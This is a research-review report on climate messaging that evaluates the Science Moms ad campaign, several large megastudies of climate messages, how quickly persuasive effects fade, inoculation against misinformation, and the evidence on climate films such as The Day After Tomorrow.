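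AVDF states that the advertisement reached 122 million people, but it aired on television only in Los Angeles, and elsewhere on some streaming services. Fortune (2026) gives the audience for the entire game as 127.7 million. The campaign's own announcement, which the blog Motherhood Moment (2025) printed, claimed just over 11 million viewers. The 122 million figure may include people who came across news coverage or online clips, or it may be the audience for the game.

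The figures for public reaction have a similar problem. In 2025 AVDF described 93% of reactions as positive or neutral. In 2026 it reported that positive sentiment outweighed negative reactions by 14 to 1. If 7% of reactions were negative, a ratio close to 14 to 1 requires counting nearly all the rest as positive, including the neutral ones. Neither figure measures a change in opinion. AVDF mentions "meaningful gains among conservative audiences" but gives no number for them.

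A much smaller outdoor campaign in and around Boulder, Colorado, had the same limitation. Boykoff, Gangadharbatla and Osnes-Stoedefalke (2026, *How advertising matters*) placed climate messages on buses and billboards for 90 days at a time in 2022 and 2023. Each message carried a QR code, and the whole campaign drew 527 scans.

In the first round, large advertisements on the outside of buses averaged 38 scans, compared with 4.5 for smaller ones with the same messages and 1.8 for those inside the buses. The researchers concluded that size matters a great deal. But in the second round, eight advertisements of the same large size drew only 35 scans in total, or about 4 each. Something other than size reduced the response by almost 90%, perhaps the new messages, the routes or the season.

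Boykoff and colleagues had no control group, did not control for how often people saw the advertisements, and collected no information about who scanned them. People who scan a climate poster probably care about the subject already. The researchers acknowledge these limits, yet conclude that creative outdoor advertising can be very effective in raising awareness or even persuading people to act. The scans cannot support that conclusion and are more useful for deciding where to put a QR code. Science Moms began with a similar measure. When Widdicombe asked about early results in 2021, Marshall pointed to the number of people clicking and sharing.

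### The message tests of 2025

The coalition's strongest published evidence comes from a message test in *Fixing Climate Communications*, a study it released in June 2026. The study covered 83,971 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Canada. About 41,100 of them, roughly half, took part in the test, which compared 11 messages with a control group. About 42,000 others answered an opinion survey, and 133 joined focus groups.

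The Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the research, reports that the best message raised support by at least 9 points in every country. In the United States, the most persuasive message described the physical effects of an overheating planet and raised support by 9 points. A message about the health risks of pollution raised it by 9 points in Britain and 15 in France, and a message about the unfair costs of climate damage to households raised it by 10 in Germany. Messages about jobs and innovation were roughly half as effective as those about consequences.

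These gains are larger than the 1 to 4 points that independent researchers have found for well-known climate messages. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the best of 11 results is probably partly due to luck. If the coalition divided its 8,500 American participants evenly, each message had about 700 readers, and the 9-point gain has a margin of error of about 5 points. Luck probably contributed even more to the largest figures, such as a 20-point gain among right-leaning Italians from a message about corporate greed. Testing 11 messages across six countries and three political groups produces 198 estimates for each question, each based on a small group.

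Support rose by 10 points on the right, from 61% to 71%, and by only 4 on the left. The coalition treats this as a sign that conservatives are more persuadable than campaigners assume. Support on the right also had more room to rise, since most people on the left already supported climate action. Neither side showed any backlash overall, and the gap between them narrowed. Support fell in only one of the 66 combinations of message and country, in Britain after a message about unity, and a single decline among that many could easily be due to chance.

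The result for "net zero", the goal of adding no more greenhouse gas to the air than is removed, comes from the opinion survey rather than the experiment, where none of the 11 messages was about net zero. "Achieving net zero" came last among nine environmental priorities in all six countries, behind goals such as reducing air pollution. People may find the term obscure, or they may care more about clean air. Marshall argues in the Salata Institute's *Why Climate Messaging Fails* (2026) that the term can backfire, but a low rank does not show that.

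The coalition also asked people to choose between a climate message and the strongest opposing one, that climate limits mean higher bills for families. People chose the climate message 57% of the time. The coalition presents this as a win, but in its opinion survey an average of about 70% across the six countries supported immediate government action. The questions differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but the argument about bills may attract some people who otherwise support climate policy. A campaign in ordinary life has to compete with that argument.

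The advice has also changed since the coalition's 2023 study. Health Policy Watch reported that in that study, an appeal to protect the next generation raised strong support by 11 points and did better than messages about health or extreme weather. Messages about health and the effects of heat are now among the most effective. The 2025 experiment included no close equivalent of the next-generation appeal, although a similar one did well in the head-to-head choices. The ranking therefore depends partly on which messages the coalition tests.

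### Arguments for and against the campaign

Supporters of Science Moms argue that it brings trusted messengers to people who would not look for climate information. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University and was not speaking for the campaign, told the Los Angeles Times that most Americans trust climate scientists and that a scientist's worry as a mother makes a compelling story. The coalition adds that silence does harm. Global news coverage of climate change fell by 38% between its 2021 peak and the end of 2025, and paid media can keep the issue in front of people when editors lose interest. Testing messages first also makes a campaign less likely to spend millions on a message that fails.

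Science Moms calls itself nonpartisan, and conservative critics object to that description. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, cites an article that links Science Moms to "dark money", meaning political funding from undisclosed donors. The coalition names many of its funders, but one of the largest, the Windward Fund, passes on money from other donors. The campaign also began in swing states days before Joe Biden became president, and in 2020 a sister organization had urged Latina mothers to vote for climate causes. These facts don't make the advertisements inaccurate, but they give opponents grounds to portray the campaign as partisan, which the choice of speakers was meant to avoid.

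Keith Zakheim, who runs a communications firm, accepts most of the coalition's findings but doubts that better messages are enough. In CleanTechnica's *Fixing Climate Communications* (2026), he argues that fossil fuel companies have spent decades blaming high energy bills on climate policy, and that a campaign about household costs has to answer that claim directly. The study found that people see clean energy as the cheaper path by 4 to 1, but he suspects that Europeans account for much of that result. Americans in energy-producing states may well disagree.

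Another objection is that the coalition largely evaluates itself. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* includes Science Moms as a case study and cites Marshall's own account of the coalition's tests as part of its evidence that the campaign works. Anthony Leiserowitz, one of the researchers who tested New Climate Voices, was on the coalition's board in 2022 and 2023. The coalition could run a similar field experiment on its next campaign for a small fraction of its annual spending.

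## Ten climate messages tested against each other

In 2025, the Potential Energy Coalition tested 11 messages against one control group. Academic researchers call this design a megastudy, a single large experiment in which they randomly assign people to one of many messages or a shared control group, then ask everyone the same questions. Three academic megastudies published since 2024 have tested climate messages on about 104,000 people in total.

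### Why researchers test messages together

*Behavioral Interventions Motivate Action to Address Climate Change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) lists the sample, task, statistical analysis, location and even time of year as possible reasons why separate papers disagree. Suppose one paper reports that a patriotic message raised concern by 5 points, and another that a health message raised it by 2. The patriotic message may be better, or its study may have recruited students, asked an easier question or taken place during a summer of wildfires. A megastudy tests every message under the same conditions, so these differences can't explain why one message does better than another.

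A shared control group also reduces the number of participants needed, since ten separate experiments need 20 groups and a megastudy of ten messages needs only 11. But if the control group happens to contain unusually unconcerned people, all ten messages will look more effective than they are. As in the coalition's test, the top message's result is probably due in part to chance.

### The messages that researchers cite most

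Voelkel and colleagues collected 157 papers on climate messaging, ranked them by three citation measures and chose the ten most-cited strategies. They first retested three well-known strategies in five studies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that these persuaded anyone. For the main test, they let the original authors revise their texts, then tried all ten strategies on 13,544 Americans. *Nature Climate Change* had accepted the study plan in August 2023, before the results existed, so the team could not quietly drop a disappointing message or outcome.

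The message that increased belief the most stated that scientists agree that people are causing climate change, and warned readers about fake debates that undermine this consensus. Another called for keeping American land pure. A "system preservation" message presented climate action as a patriotic way to protect the American way of life. A "gains" message emphasized the benefits of acting rather than the harms of not acting, and a "warmth" message linked climate action to a more caring society.

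Six of the ten messages significantly changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 points. The consensus message raised belief in climate change by 3.1 points, the purity message raised concern by 2.5, and the system preservation message raised intentions to act politically by 3.7. Voelkel and colleagues put the gain in belief at about 14% of the gap between the parties, which implies a gap of roughly 22 points. The warmth message slightly lowered concern, by 0.8 points. According to Reinhart and Pobis, Voelkel compared a short message to a session of physical therapy, which can show what would help but does not fix the problem.

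The messages did better in the main test than in the earlier replications. Rewriting them may have helped, since the messages that the original authors revised most tended to have larger effects. But the correlation was only 0.29, which could easily be due to chance with ten messages.

It is also unclear why the most effective messages worked, because they changed several feelings at once, including patriotism, disgust, personal relevance and a sense of threat to the American way of life. The purity message may not persuade through ideas of purity, so a campaign can't assume that a new message based on the same theory will do as well.

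### Bringing the future closer

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, had earlier tested 11 treatments on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In most of the treatments, participants did more than read, and some wrote letters or answered quizzes. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The researchers then measured four outcomes.

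| Outcome | Measure | Most effective treatment | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rated accuracy of four statements, 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel close | +2.3 points |
| Policy support | Support for nine policies, 0 to 100 | Letter to a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a fact about meat, dairy and emissions | Frightening facts about climate change | +12.1 points |
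| Effortful action | Up to eight pages of number-checking, each paying for a real tree | None | No gain, and several treatments reduced it |

Two of these treatments dealt with distance in time in opposite ways. The treatment on closeness presented climate change as already causing harm. Participants read that it already affects every region, then about two recent disasters in their own part of the world. Americans, for example, read about the 2021 heat wave and the 2017 hurricanes. Participants then selected which parts of their lives, from food to mental health, climate change affects, and learned that the correct answer was all of them. Finally, they described what climate change would do to their family and community, as if it were happening that day.

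This treatment raised belief most among people who were uncertain, and it also raised belief among many skeptics. But its text also stated that humans are the main cause of climate change and reminded people of deadly disasters. Either could raise belief without making climate change feel closer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of closeness. The treatment also reduced tree planting, which fits van Valkengoed and colleagues' doubts about this approach.

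For the letter, participants thought of a child under five, imagined that child as an adult with a family in about 2055, and wrote a message for the family to find. They described what they had done and wanted to do to leave a habitable planet, and how they hoped to be remembered. They had three minutes, and the researchers encouraged them to write at least 100 words.

Most treatments that raised policy support did so mainly among people who already believed in climate change, but the letter worked across nearly the whole range of belief. Doell told Anthropocene, in *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), that in the United States the letter was a good way to reach people on the right and usually the best way to reach people on the left. Sinclair and colleagues likewise found that having people imagine a future involving themselves or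 those close to them was among the most effective approaches.

These results suggest that people can care about a distant date if someone they know will be alive then. They are less useful as evidence for advertising. Participants had to write about their own efforts, and no comparison group wrote a letter on another subject, so the act of writing may have caused much of the effect. The Science Moms advertisement about a girl growing up uses a similar idea, but viewers only watch for 30 seconds and don't write anything.

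### Fear, sharing and the limits of tailoring

Frightening facts made people much more willing to share climate information, even those who generally did not believe in climate change. This could help a campaign get earned media. But Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the same facts lowered policy support among participants with low to moderate initial belief. A frightening post might therefore spread widely and cause some backlash among the skeptics it reaches. The evidence for this backlash is weaker than the evidence for the average effects, because the researchers did not measure belief before the treatments and had to estimate it statistically.

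The researchers also built a website that displays results by country, politics, age and income, and argued that campaigns should fit the message to the audience. For example, the scientific consensus message raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But the Romanian sample had only 411 people in 12 groups, or about 34 per group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The true effect in Romania could therefore be zero, and a campaign would be unwise to choose a message based on this result without testing it again.

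### From opinion to advocacy

Someone can support a climate policy and never mention it to a politician. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues tried to move people to act, with 17 treatments and 31,324 Americans. They grouped the outcomes into three kinds of advocacy:

- public, such as joining a climate group's mailing list or committing to attend a march
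- political, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative
- financial, meaning donating to an environmental organization or committing to leave a bank that invests in fossil fuels

The most consistent treatment combined examples of successful collective action with the personal rewards of taking part. It raised public advocacy by 10 points and political advocacy by 6, on indexes from 0 to 100. A purity treatment raised financial advocacy the most, by 6 points. Correcting people's ideas about what climate change costs households had the largest effect on commitments to fly less and eat less beef, also 6 points. In each case, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of the best treatment from that of the second best.

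The collective action treatment had an advantage over most of the other treatments because it promoted the same actions that the researchers invited participants to take minutes later. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, the treatment asked participants whether sharing a video, writing to an official, donating money and joining a march help to fight climate change. It then told them that each one does, and that taking action would bring them happiness and friends. Some participants may have accepted the invitations because they had just heard the right answer.

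Goldwert and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning collective action may have helped, and suggest testing this separately. Their follow-up experiments found that belief in collective success and positive emotion worked better together than either did alone. Even if mentioning collective action caused part of the effect, the result is useful because a campaign can also name the action it wants.

Two popular messages had no effect on any kind of advocacy. One told people that climate action also brings economic growth and better health, and the other stressed Americans' shared responsibility for past emissions. Messages about jobs and innovation had also been relatively weak in the coalition's tests.

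The letter to a future generation, the most effective treatment for policy support in the 63-country study, did not increase political advocacy here. It did increase financial advocacy and commitments to change personal habits. Its apparent effect on public advocacy became statistically uncertain after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

### When action has a cost

None of the ten messages in Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy increased donations. The consensus message, which had the largest effect on belief, lowered them by about 4 points, and the gains message lowered them among Republicans. Messages with larger effects on attitudes did not tend to have larger effects on donations, so campaigners have no reason to expect the message with the best attitude scores to raise the most money.

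*Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* found a similar gap among 935 climate skeptics, who read either one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or an unrelated article. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of the problem by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that weighted beliefs, policy support, actions and a donation equally rose by only 0.07, mostly because of the change in beliefs.

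Yet in Goldwert and colleagues' study, the purity treatment raised real donations by 7% of the maximum a participant could give. This directly conflicts with the other megastudy, in which a purity message raised concern but not donations. Robb Willer of Stanford worked on both. The treatment that raised donations combined a text with an exercise. Participants considered polluted air in the Great Smoky Mountains and burning sequoias, reported how disgusted they felt, and wrote about how Americans were failing to keep such places pure. The exercise may explain the different results, or the donation tasks may have differed in a way that mattered.

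Another effortful action in the same study was writing a letter to a representative, which the researchers delivered. The patriotic treatment worked best, raising the odds of writing by 27%, which corresponds to an increase from 41% of participants in the control group to about 47%. The result held when the researchers counted only letters in favor of climate action. This result and the gain in political intentions that Voelkel and colleagues found make patriotism a promising theme for campaigns that want people to contact politicians.

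In the 63-country study, the treatments that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may just have wanted to finish the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each treatment took, five treatments seemed to increase planting, including the consensus and patriotic ones. This is suggestive at best, because the treatment itself affected how long people spent. There was also little room for improvement, because 53% of participants in the control group completed all eight pages, the maximum.

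Another explanation, according to the researchers, is that a message that makes climate change seem overwhelming may also make planting one tree seem pointless. If so, frightening campaigns should do more harm when they ask for small personal actions than when they ask for policy changes, but the researchers did not test this.

### Whether one message suits both parties

The messages' effects seldom differed between Republicans and Democrats, although campaigners often assume that the two parties need different messages. Voelkel and colleagues ran 90 tests for party differences, and 12 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce four or five, so some of the differences are probably real. Effects differed more often by how concerned people were beforehand, in 26 of 90 tests, and were generally larger among those already concerned. Climate Advocacy Lab, an American organization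 that passes research on to campaigners, also reports from a review of earlier experiments that Democrats and Republicans are about equally persuadable.

The parties differed more in Goldwert and colleagues' results. Many treatments increased advocacy among Democrats, but most had little effect among Republicans. The main exception was the purity treatment, which raised Republicans' financial advocacy by 7 points. A treatment about cooperation between the parties, with videos of Joe Biden and the Republican senator Rob Portman, did not come first on any of the main outcomes.

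Sample size may explain some of this contrast. The study had 6,496 Republicans and 10,152 Democrats, or roughly 360 and 560 in each group. With groups that size, a treatment's effects on the two parties would have to differ by nearly 6 points before the difference was clear. But the outcomes also involve different levels of commitment. A Republican can become slightly more certain that the planet is warming and still not want to join a climate group or march with one.

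The coalition found yet another pattern, with larger gains on the right than on the left. Campaigners can probably use one good message for everybody if they want to change beliefs, but they should test their message on each party separately if they want people to take up advocacy.

### From a paid panel to a public campaign

All three megastudies measured their main effects within minutes, mostly on people who had signed up to take surveys. Such samples are good enough for ranking messages but poor for estimating how much a campaign would achieve.

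The most obvious difference between the experiment and a media campaign is attention. Vlasceanu and colleagues collected 83,927 completed surveys and discarded 29% of them because participants failed an attention check or a practice task. An advertiser can't discard an inattentive audience, as Carnes and Henderson found with their climate postcards.

Survey participants also promise more than they are likely to do. In Goldwert and colleagues' control group, which saw no climate message, 65% committed to attending a climate march, but only 19% reported signing a petition, which is much easier. Effects on commitments are less informative than effects on letters and donations.

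If the consensus message reached 30% of the public and lost half its effect over time, as in the earlier example, its 3.1-point gain in belief would shrink to about 0.5 points across the whole public. The effect could be larger with repetition or smaller with opposing messages, but none of the megastudies tested either.

The results also provide little evidence about how long the effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks and found no difference between the control group and any treatment group. Only about a quarter replied, which the researchers consider too few to detect lasting effects. Still, that left around 450 people per group. By a rough calculation, that is enough to detect the strongest initial effect, 0.3 standard deviations, more than 99% of the time if it had lasted in full, and an effect half that size about 60% of the time. The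 strongest effect had therefore probably weakened, though the people who replied were on average nine years younger than the original sample and may have responded differently from the start.

Researchers' expectations are not a good substitute for testing. In a linked experiment that Vlasceanu and colleagues describe, academics predicted the American results on beliefs and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

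Danielle Deiseroth, who used to run the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, argues that generic climate messages always test well but bring few political benefits because voters rank other issues higher. *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one* (Deiseroth, 2026) responds to a report that urged politicians to keep talking about climate change. The megastudies do not settle the dispute because they measured people's views on climate change on its own, while voters have to weigh it against prices, jobs and other issues.

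## Climate science in the news and how fast its effect fades

Reading an accurate article about climate change usually makes people's beliefs more accurate, yet many Americans have stayed misinformed about it for decades. To explain this, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, tested whether the effect of reading wears off and whether other articles cancel it. They surveyed the same people four times, and 2,898 were still taking part at the end.

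### Four surveys of the same people

The first survey recorded people's views before they had read anything. In the second and third, the researchers randomly assigned articles to read, and in the fourth they only repeated their questions. Porter's slides, *Science Misinformation*, list three kinds of articles: news about climate science, opinion pieces casting doubt on climate change, and news about the political debate over it. Some people read varying amounts of each, and others read about unrelated subjects.

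This design separates the two explanations. Some participants could read science coverage and later a skeptical opinion piece, while others read the same coverage and then nothing more about the climate. If the second group lost its gains, the cause was time or whatever its members saw at home. Any extra loss in the first group came from the opinion piece.

Right after reading science coverage, people had more accurate beliefs about climate change and were more in favor of government action. This was also true of Republicans and of people who had denied that humans are changing the climate. But both gains faded over time, and Nyhan and colleagues describe the improvement in accuracy as short-lived.

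Skeptical opinion pieces sped up the loss. Ethan Porter told GW Today, the news site of George Washington University, that they "all but eliminated" the benefit of science coverage. Republicans reacted to these pieces more than Democrats did. Articles about the political dispute did not weaken the effect of science coverage, which is surprising given how closely climate opinion follows party. Perhaps readers already knew where each party stood, whereas the opinion pieces gave them reasons to doubt the science.

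The rise in support for government action is harder to reconcile with other research. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* reports an experiment in which people learned how far scientists agree about climate change. Their beliefs changed in the short run, but they became no more likely to think policy action was warranted or to donate real money. Many also distrusted the information. News articles typically describe events and consequences too, which may be why they raised support for policy when a statement of scientific agreement did not, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

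### Sixty articles that nobody expected to work

Real newspaper articles can also persuade climate skeptics. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, the 2025 experiment on 935 skeptics, drew its articles from 3.6 million published in English between 1990 and 2020. The researchers took a random sample of short ones and used ratings from online participants to find the 60 that seemed most likely to persuade a skeptic. Another 795 people, a mix of skeptics, moderates and climate advocates, predicted how much each article would change different readers' minds.

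Advocates expected almost no change among skeptics. Skeptics expected a large backlash, with the articles pushing people like themselves 0.52 standard deviations further away from supporting climate action. Both groups were too pessimistic, since belief in urgency rose by 0.23.

A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. A rise of 0.23 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the skeptics to above 59% of them. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, that rise would be 4.6 points.

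Policy support, intentions to act and donations did not change on average. The experiment's combined index rose by 0.07, close to the average effect of 0.08 in a review of 76 earlier experiments, so the articles were about as effective as the typical climate message. The researchers call the gain in belief considerable and compare that gain with the 0.08 average, but the combined index is a fairer comparison because the average pools many kinds of climate attitude.

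Most of the articles dealt with the severity of climate change and hardly mentioned specific policies, which may partly explain the gap between belief and policy. Readers had more reason to worry but no proposal to support. The researchers also suggest that some skeptics may doubt the science because they don't want the policies. If so, correcting their beliefs would remove a justification for their opposition, but they still wouldn't want the policies.

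Among milder skeptics, belief in urgency rose by 0.28 standard deviations, and policy support rose too. Strong skeptics showed a smaller gain in belief, no gain in policy support, and slightly more negative emotion after reading. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for a campaign to test than as a finding.

The forecasts also didn't help in choosing among the articles. Skeptics and advocates agreed that 35 of the 60 would backfire, but those 35 raised belief about as much as the ones on which the two groups disagreed. A press officer who drops an article because they expect it only to annoy readers is making the same kind of guess. Participants answered right after reading, so the experiment provides no evidence about how they felt a week later.

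### What is left after a day, a week or a month

Television advertisements showed the fastest decay on record. In *Outside Lobbying over the Airwaves* (2022), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman randomly assigned 31,404 American voters to three weeks of advertisements about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. They surveyed some voters while the advertisements were running and others one or three days after they stopped. Voters remembered seeing the advertisements, but three of the four advertisements had minimal effects on opinion. The fourth changed opinion, but its effect disappeared within a day.

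The effects of news articles and clips seem to last longer. In three survey experiments, political scientists gave Americans either partisan news from Fox News or MSNBC or nonpolitical material about food, then questioned them again about a week later. After an MSNBC clip in favor of breaking up big technology companies, people wanted to break up an average of 0.49 more companies than the comparison group did. A week later the difference was 0.23, or 47% of the original effect. A Fox News clip arguing the other side kept 37% of its effect.

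These percentages are very uncertain because each divides one imprecise estimate by another. Even if the first MSNBC figure were exactly right, the uncertainty in the second would put the share of the effect that remained anywhere from 11% to 83%. Only about half of the people who watched the clips returned for the second survey. In the experiment on marijuana legalization, the effect of a Fox News article appeared larger two weeks later than on the first day, but participants had chosen another article to read in the meantime, which may have contributed to the increase, and chance could explain the rest.

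Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Their five experiments, with 11,759 participants, tested "inoculation": warning people about a misleading claim, and explaining what is wrong with it, before they encounter it. In the climate experiment, participants read such a warning and later saw a petition that falsely suggests scientists disagree about global warming. The researchers then asked them what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

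Without the warning, the petition lowered people's average estimate from 84% to 80%. With the warning, the average rose from 85% to 92%. The gap between the two groups was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. Among participants who read the warning again on about the eighth day, as a "booster", the effect on day 29 was 0.48 standard deviations.

| What people saw | What researchers measured | Delay | Share of the first effect left |
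|---|---|---|---|
| The one effective television advertisement | Opinion on the issue | 1 day | Almost none |
| MSNBC clip | Number of technology companies to break up | About 1 week | 47% |
| Fox News clip | Number of technology companies to break up | About 1 week | 37%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Game about misinformation techniques | Trust in misleading posts | 9 days | 31%, not distinguishable from zero |
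| Climate warning, read once | Estimate of scientific agreement | 8 days | 52% |
| Climate warning, read once | Estimate of scientific agreement | 29 days | 38% |
| Climate warning, read twice | Estimate of scientific agreement | 29 days | 64% |

The climate warning lost 48% of its effect in the first eight days but then faded more slowly, and 38% was left on day 29. If it had kept fading at the initial rate, only 9% would have been left. Experiments with newspaper opinion pieces found a similar pattern, with about half the effect gone after ten days and little further loss for up to a month. A survey in the last week of a campaign will therefore overstate the campaign's lasting effect, while a survey a month later may come fairly close to it.

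The warning is an easy case, however, because researchers told people that nearly all climate scientists agree and then asked them how many agree. Someone can remember a number for a month without caring more about climate policy. The outcomes in the table closest to policy support are opinion after the television advertisement and the number of companies to break up, and the share of the effect that survived for those ranges from almost nothing to about half. In the advocacy megastudy, researchers also found no detectable effect on advocacy after two weeks.

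### Why the effects fade

The simplest explanation for the fading is that people forget. Maertens and colleagues measured how much people remembered of the warning and how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Memory better predicted how long the effect lasted. Reading the warning twice improved memory by 0.74 standard deviations but did not increase motivation. If forgetting is the main problem, campaigns need memorable material, and reminders can be short because they only have to refresh what the audience once knew.

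Reading the warning a second time improved memory more than it improved resistance. On day 29, people who had read it twice were only 0.19 standard deviations more resistant than those who had read it once, and the difference could be due to chance. People who remember a message well may also have paid more attention or agreed with it more to begin with. In the television experiment, voters still recalled the advertisements, and even a fact from one of them, when the effect on opinion was gone, which is further evidence against forgetting as the explanation. Forgetting probably accounts for much of the loss of facts and less of the loss of persuasion.

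The second explanation, opposing messages, has the strongest evidence. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment in which 2,167 people estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A message about the scientific consensus raised the estimate by about 20 percentage points, and a message disputing the consensus lowered it by 9. If the two effects simply added up, the estimates of people who read both would have risen by 11 points, but they stayed roughly the same. Readers who see two sources contradict each other may disregard both, so an opponent can cancel an expensive campaign with a message that has much less effect on its own.

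A news outlet can itself supply the opposing message through "false balance", giving a few contrarians the same space as the scientific mainstream. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that such coverage harmed people's perception of the consensus more than it harmed their other climate attitudes, and that stating the consensus alongside it offset the damage. Journalists who quote a contrarian can therefore mislead readers less by also reporting what most scientists think.

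Warning people in advance, known as inoculation, helped protect the consensus message in the 2,167-person experiment. It did less well in a larger test, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, where none of the six kinds of inoculation strengthened people's belief that climate change is real, that humans cause it or that its consequences are bad. The researchers could rule out effects on overall belief larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but many climate messages have smaller effects than that. Belief was also already high, at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Inoculation seems better at protecting knowledge of one fact than at changing what people think about climate change as a whole.

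A third explanation is that people drift back to their party's position. An article can briefly change a Republican reader's mind, but the reader goes on hearing party leaders whose views haven't changed. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that partisan cues in news coverage, particularly from leading Democrats, drove the long-run growth of Republican skepticism. On this account, repeating the science brings only temporary gains, and a lasting change would need different cues, such as Republicans speaking up for climate action. The 2019 experiment with conservative speakers included no later survey to test whether their effect lasted.

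Nyhan and colleagues' result on political coverage counts somewhat against this explanation, since articles full of partisan cues did not erode what people had learned. But when people have heard a cue for twenty years, repeating it in one more article may have no further effect, even though the cue could still pull them back toward their earlier views over several months. A better test would compare how fast the effect fades in different groups. Forgetting should make it fade at about the same rate in both parties, while partisan cues should make it fade faster among Republicans, especially those who follow politics closely. Opposing messages should make it fade fastest among people whose usual news sources publish skeptical opinion. All three processes probably operate at once, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

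### How often a campaign would have to repeat itself

How often a campaign should repeat its message depends on whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. Suppose each repetition only restores the effect to its first-day level. At the decay rates in the climate warning experiment, and assuming steady losses between measurements, a message every 29 days would maintain an average of 54% of the first-day effect. A message every eight days would maintain 76%. The campaign would pay for more than three and a half times as many messages to get about 40% more effect.

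If each exposure instead adds its full effect to whatever remains of the earlier effects, 3.5 times as many messages would produce 3.5 times the average effect. Heavy advertising would then be worth the money for as long as the campaign could afford it.

On day 29, about 21 days after the second (booster) reading, 64% of the effect remained. About 43% should have remained if the second reading had only restored the effect, and about 81% if the effects of the two readings had added up fully. The uncertainty range for the 64% figure runs from 39% to 90%, which includes both predictions.

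The political scientists who tested partisan news had the same difficulty. They found no reliable evidence that reading two articles had more effect than reading one, but no combination of first and second article had more than 148 readers. They calculated that if a second article were exactly as effective as the first, a simple experiment with three groups would need about 12,000 people to detect its effect, and their original design would need more than 36,000. A second article probably has less effect than the first, so either design would probably need even more people. Large campaigns reach that many people in a day, so they could run the experiment more easily than universities, by randomly assigning some areas to receive twice as much advertising as others.

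Repetition also makes climate-skeptical claims more believable. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the truth of statements about climate and weather. Fifteen minutes later, participants saw another set, half of which repeated earlier statements. They found the repeated claims more believable, and the increase was about the same for skeptical claims as for scientific ones. According to the University of Southern California, about 90% of the participants accepted climate science.

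The two experiments had only 52 and 120 participants, and an effect measured after 15 minutes may not last a week. They still give campaigners a reason to be careful with advertisements that repeat a myth to rebut it, because viewers who half listen may remember only the myth. If skeptical outlets repeat their claims every day, the right frequency for a campaign depends on how often those outlets do so as well as on how fast its audience forgets.

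News coverage used to provide much of this repetition for free, but global climate coverage fell 38% from its 2021 peak to the end of 2025. Someone who used to come across a climate story every ten days would now come across one about every 16 days. If each story only restores the effect of the last, and the effect fades as the climate warning's did, the average effect on that person drops by about an eighth. If the effects of stories add up, it drops by the full 38%, and campaigners would have to buy more than a third of the original exposure to make up the difference. Both estimates assume that the missing stories were about climate science. If skeptical opinion pieces disappeared at the same rate, the remaining science coverage would also face less opposition.

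## Climate films, Al Gore and the growth of the party divide

A feature film holds its audience for about two hours, far longer than an advertisement or a news article, and a successful one also brings a climate campaign a lot of unpaid publicity. Researchers have evaluated three well-known climate films: *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a disaster film; *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), a documentary starring former US vice president Al Gore; and *Don't Look Up* (2021), a satire. Gore's film is also central to a dispute over whether prominent publicity by Democrats turned Republicans against climate science.

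### The Day After Tomorrow and an audience that chose itself

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and causes an ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz, who later helped to test New Climate Voices, surveyed Americans a week before the film opened and again after it had played for three weekends. According to *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), the second survey included extra viewers of the film so he could compare them with people who had not seen it.

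Leiserowitz, in an article also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more worried, more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they would change their behavior. The film also seemed to affect how they intended to vote, perhaps because it portrayed the Bush administration unfavorably.

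People who already cared about climate change, or disliked the administration, may have been more likely to buy a ticket. A column on the website Big Think describes the same pattern for other films: *The Passion of the Christ* drew people who were already religious, and *Fahrenheit 9/11*, a documentary critical of George W. Bush, drew few Republicans. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but two people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate.

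The strongest evidence that the film had an effect is that viewers were more likely than non-viewers to think global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age, as happens in the film. Concern about the climate might lead someone to see it, but few people would have gone because they already expected an ice age. Viewers probably got this idea from the film, so it may have taught them an exaggerated version of the science as well as raised their concern.

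About 10% of Americans saw the film. Even if it caused the whole 11-point difference in concern, it would have raised national concern by only about 1.1 points, too little for two ordinary polls to detect. The survey before the release therefore couldn't show whether the film had made viewers more concerned or they had been more concerned already.

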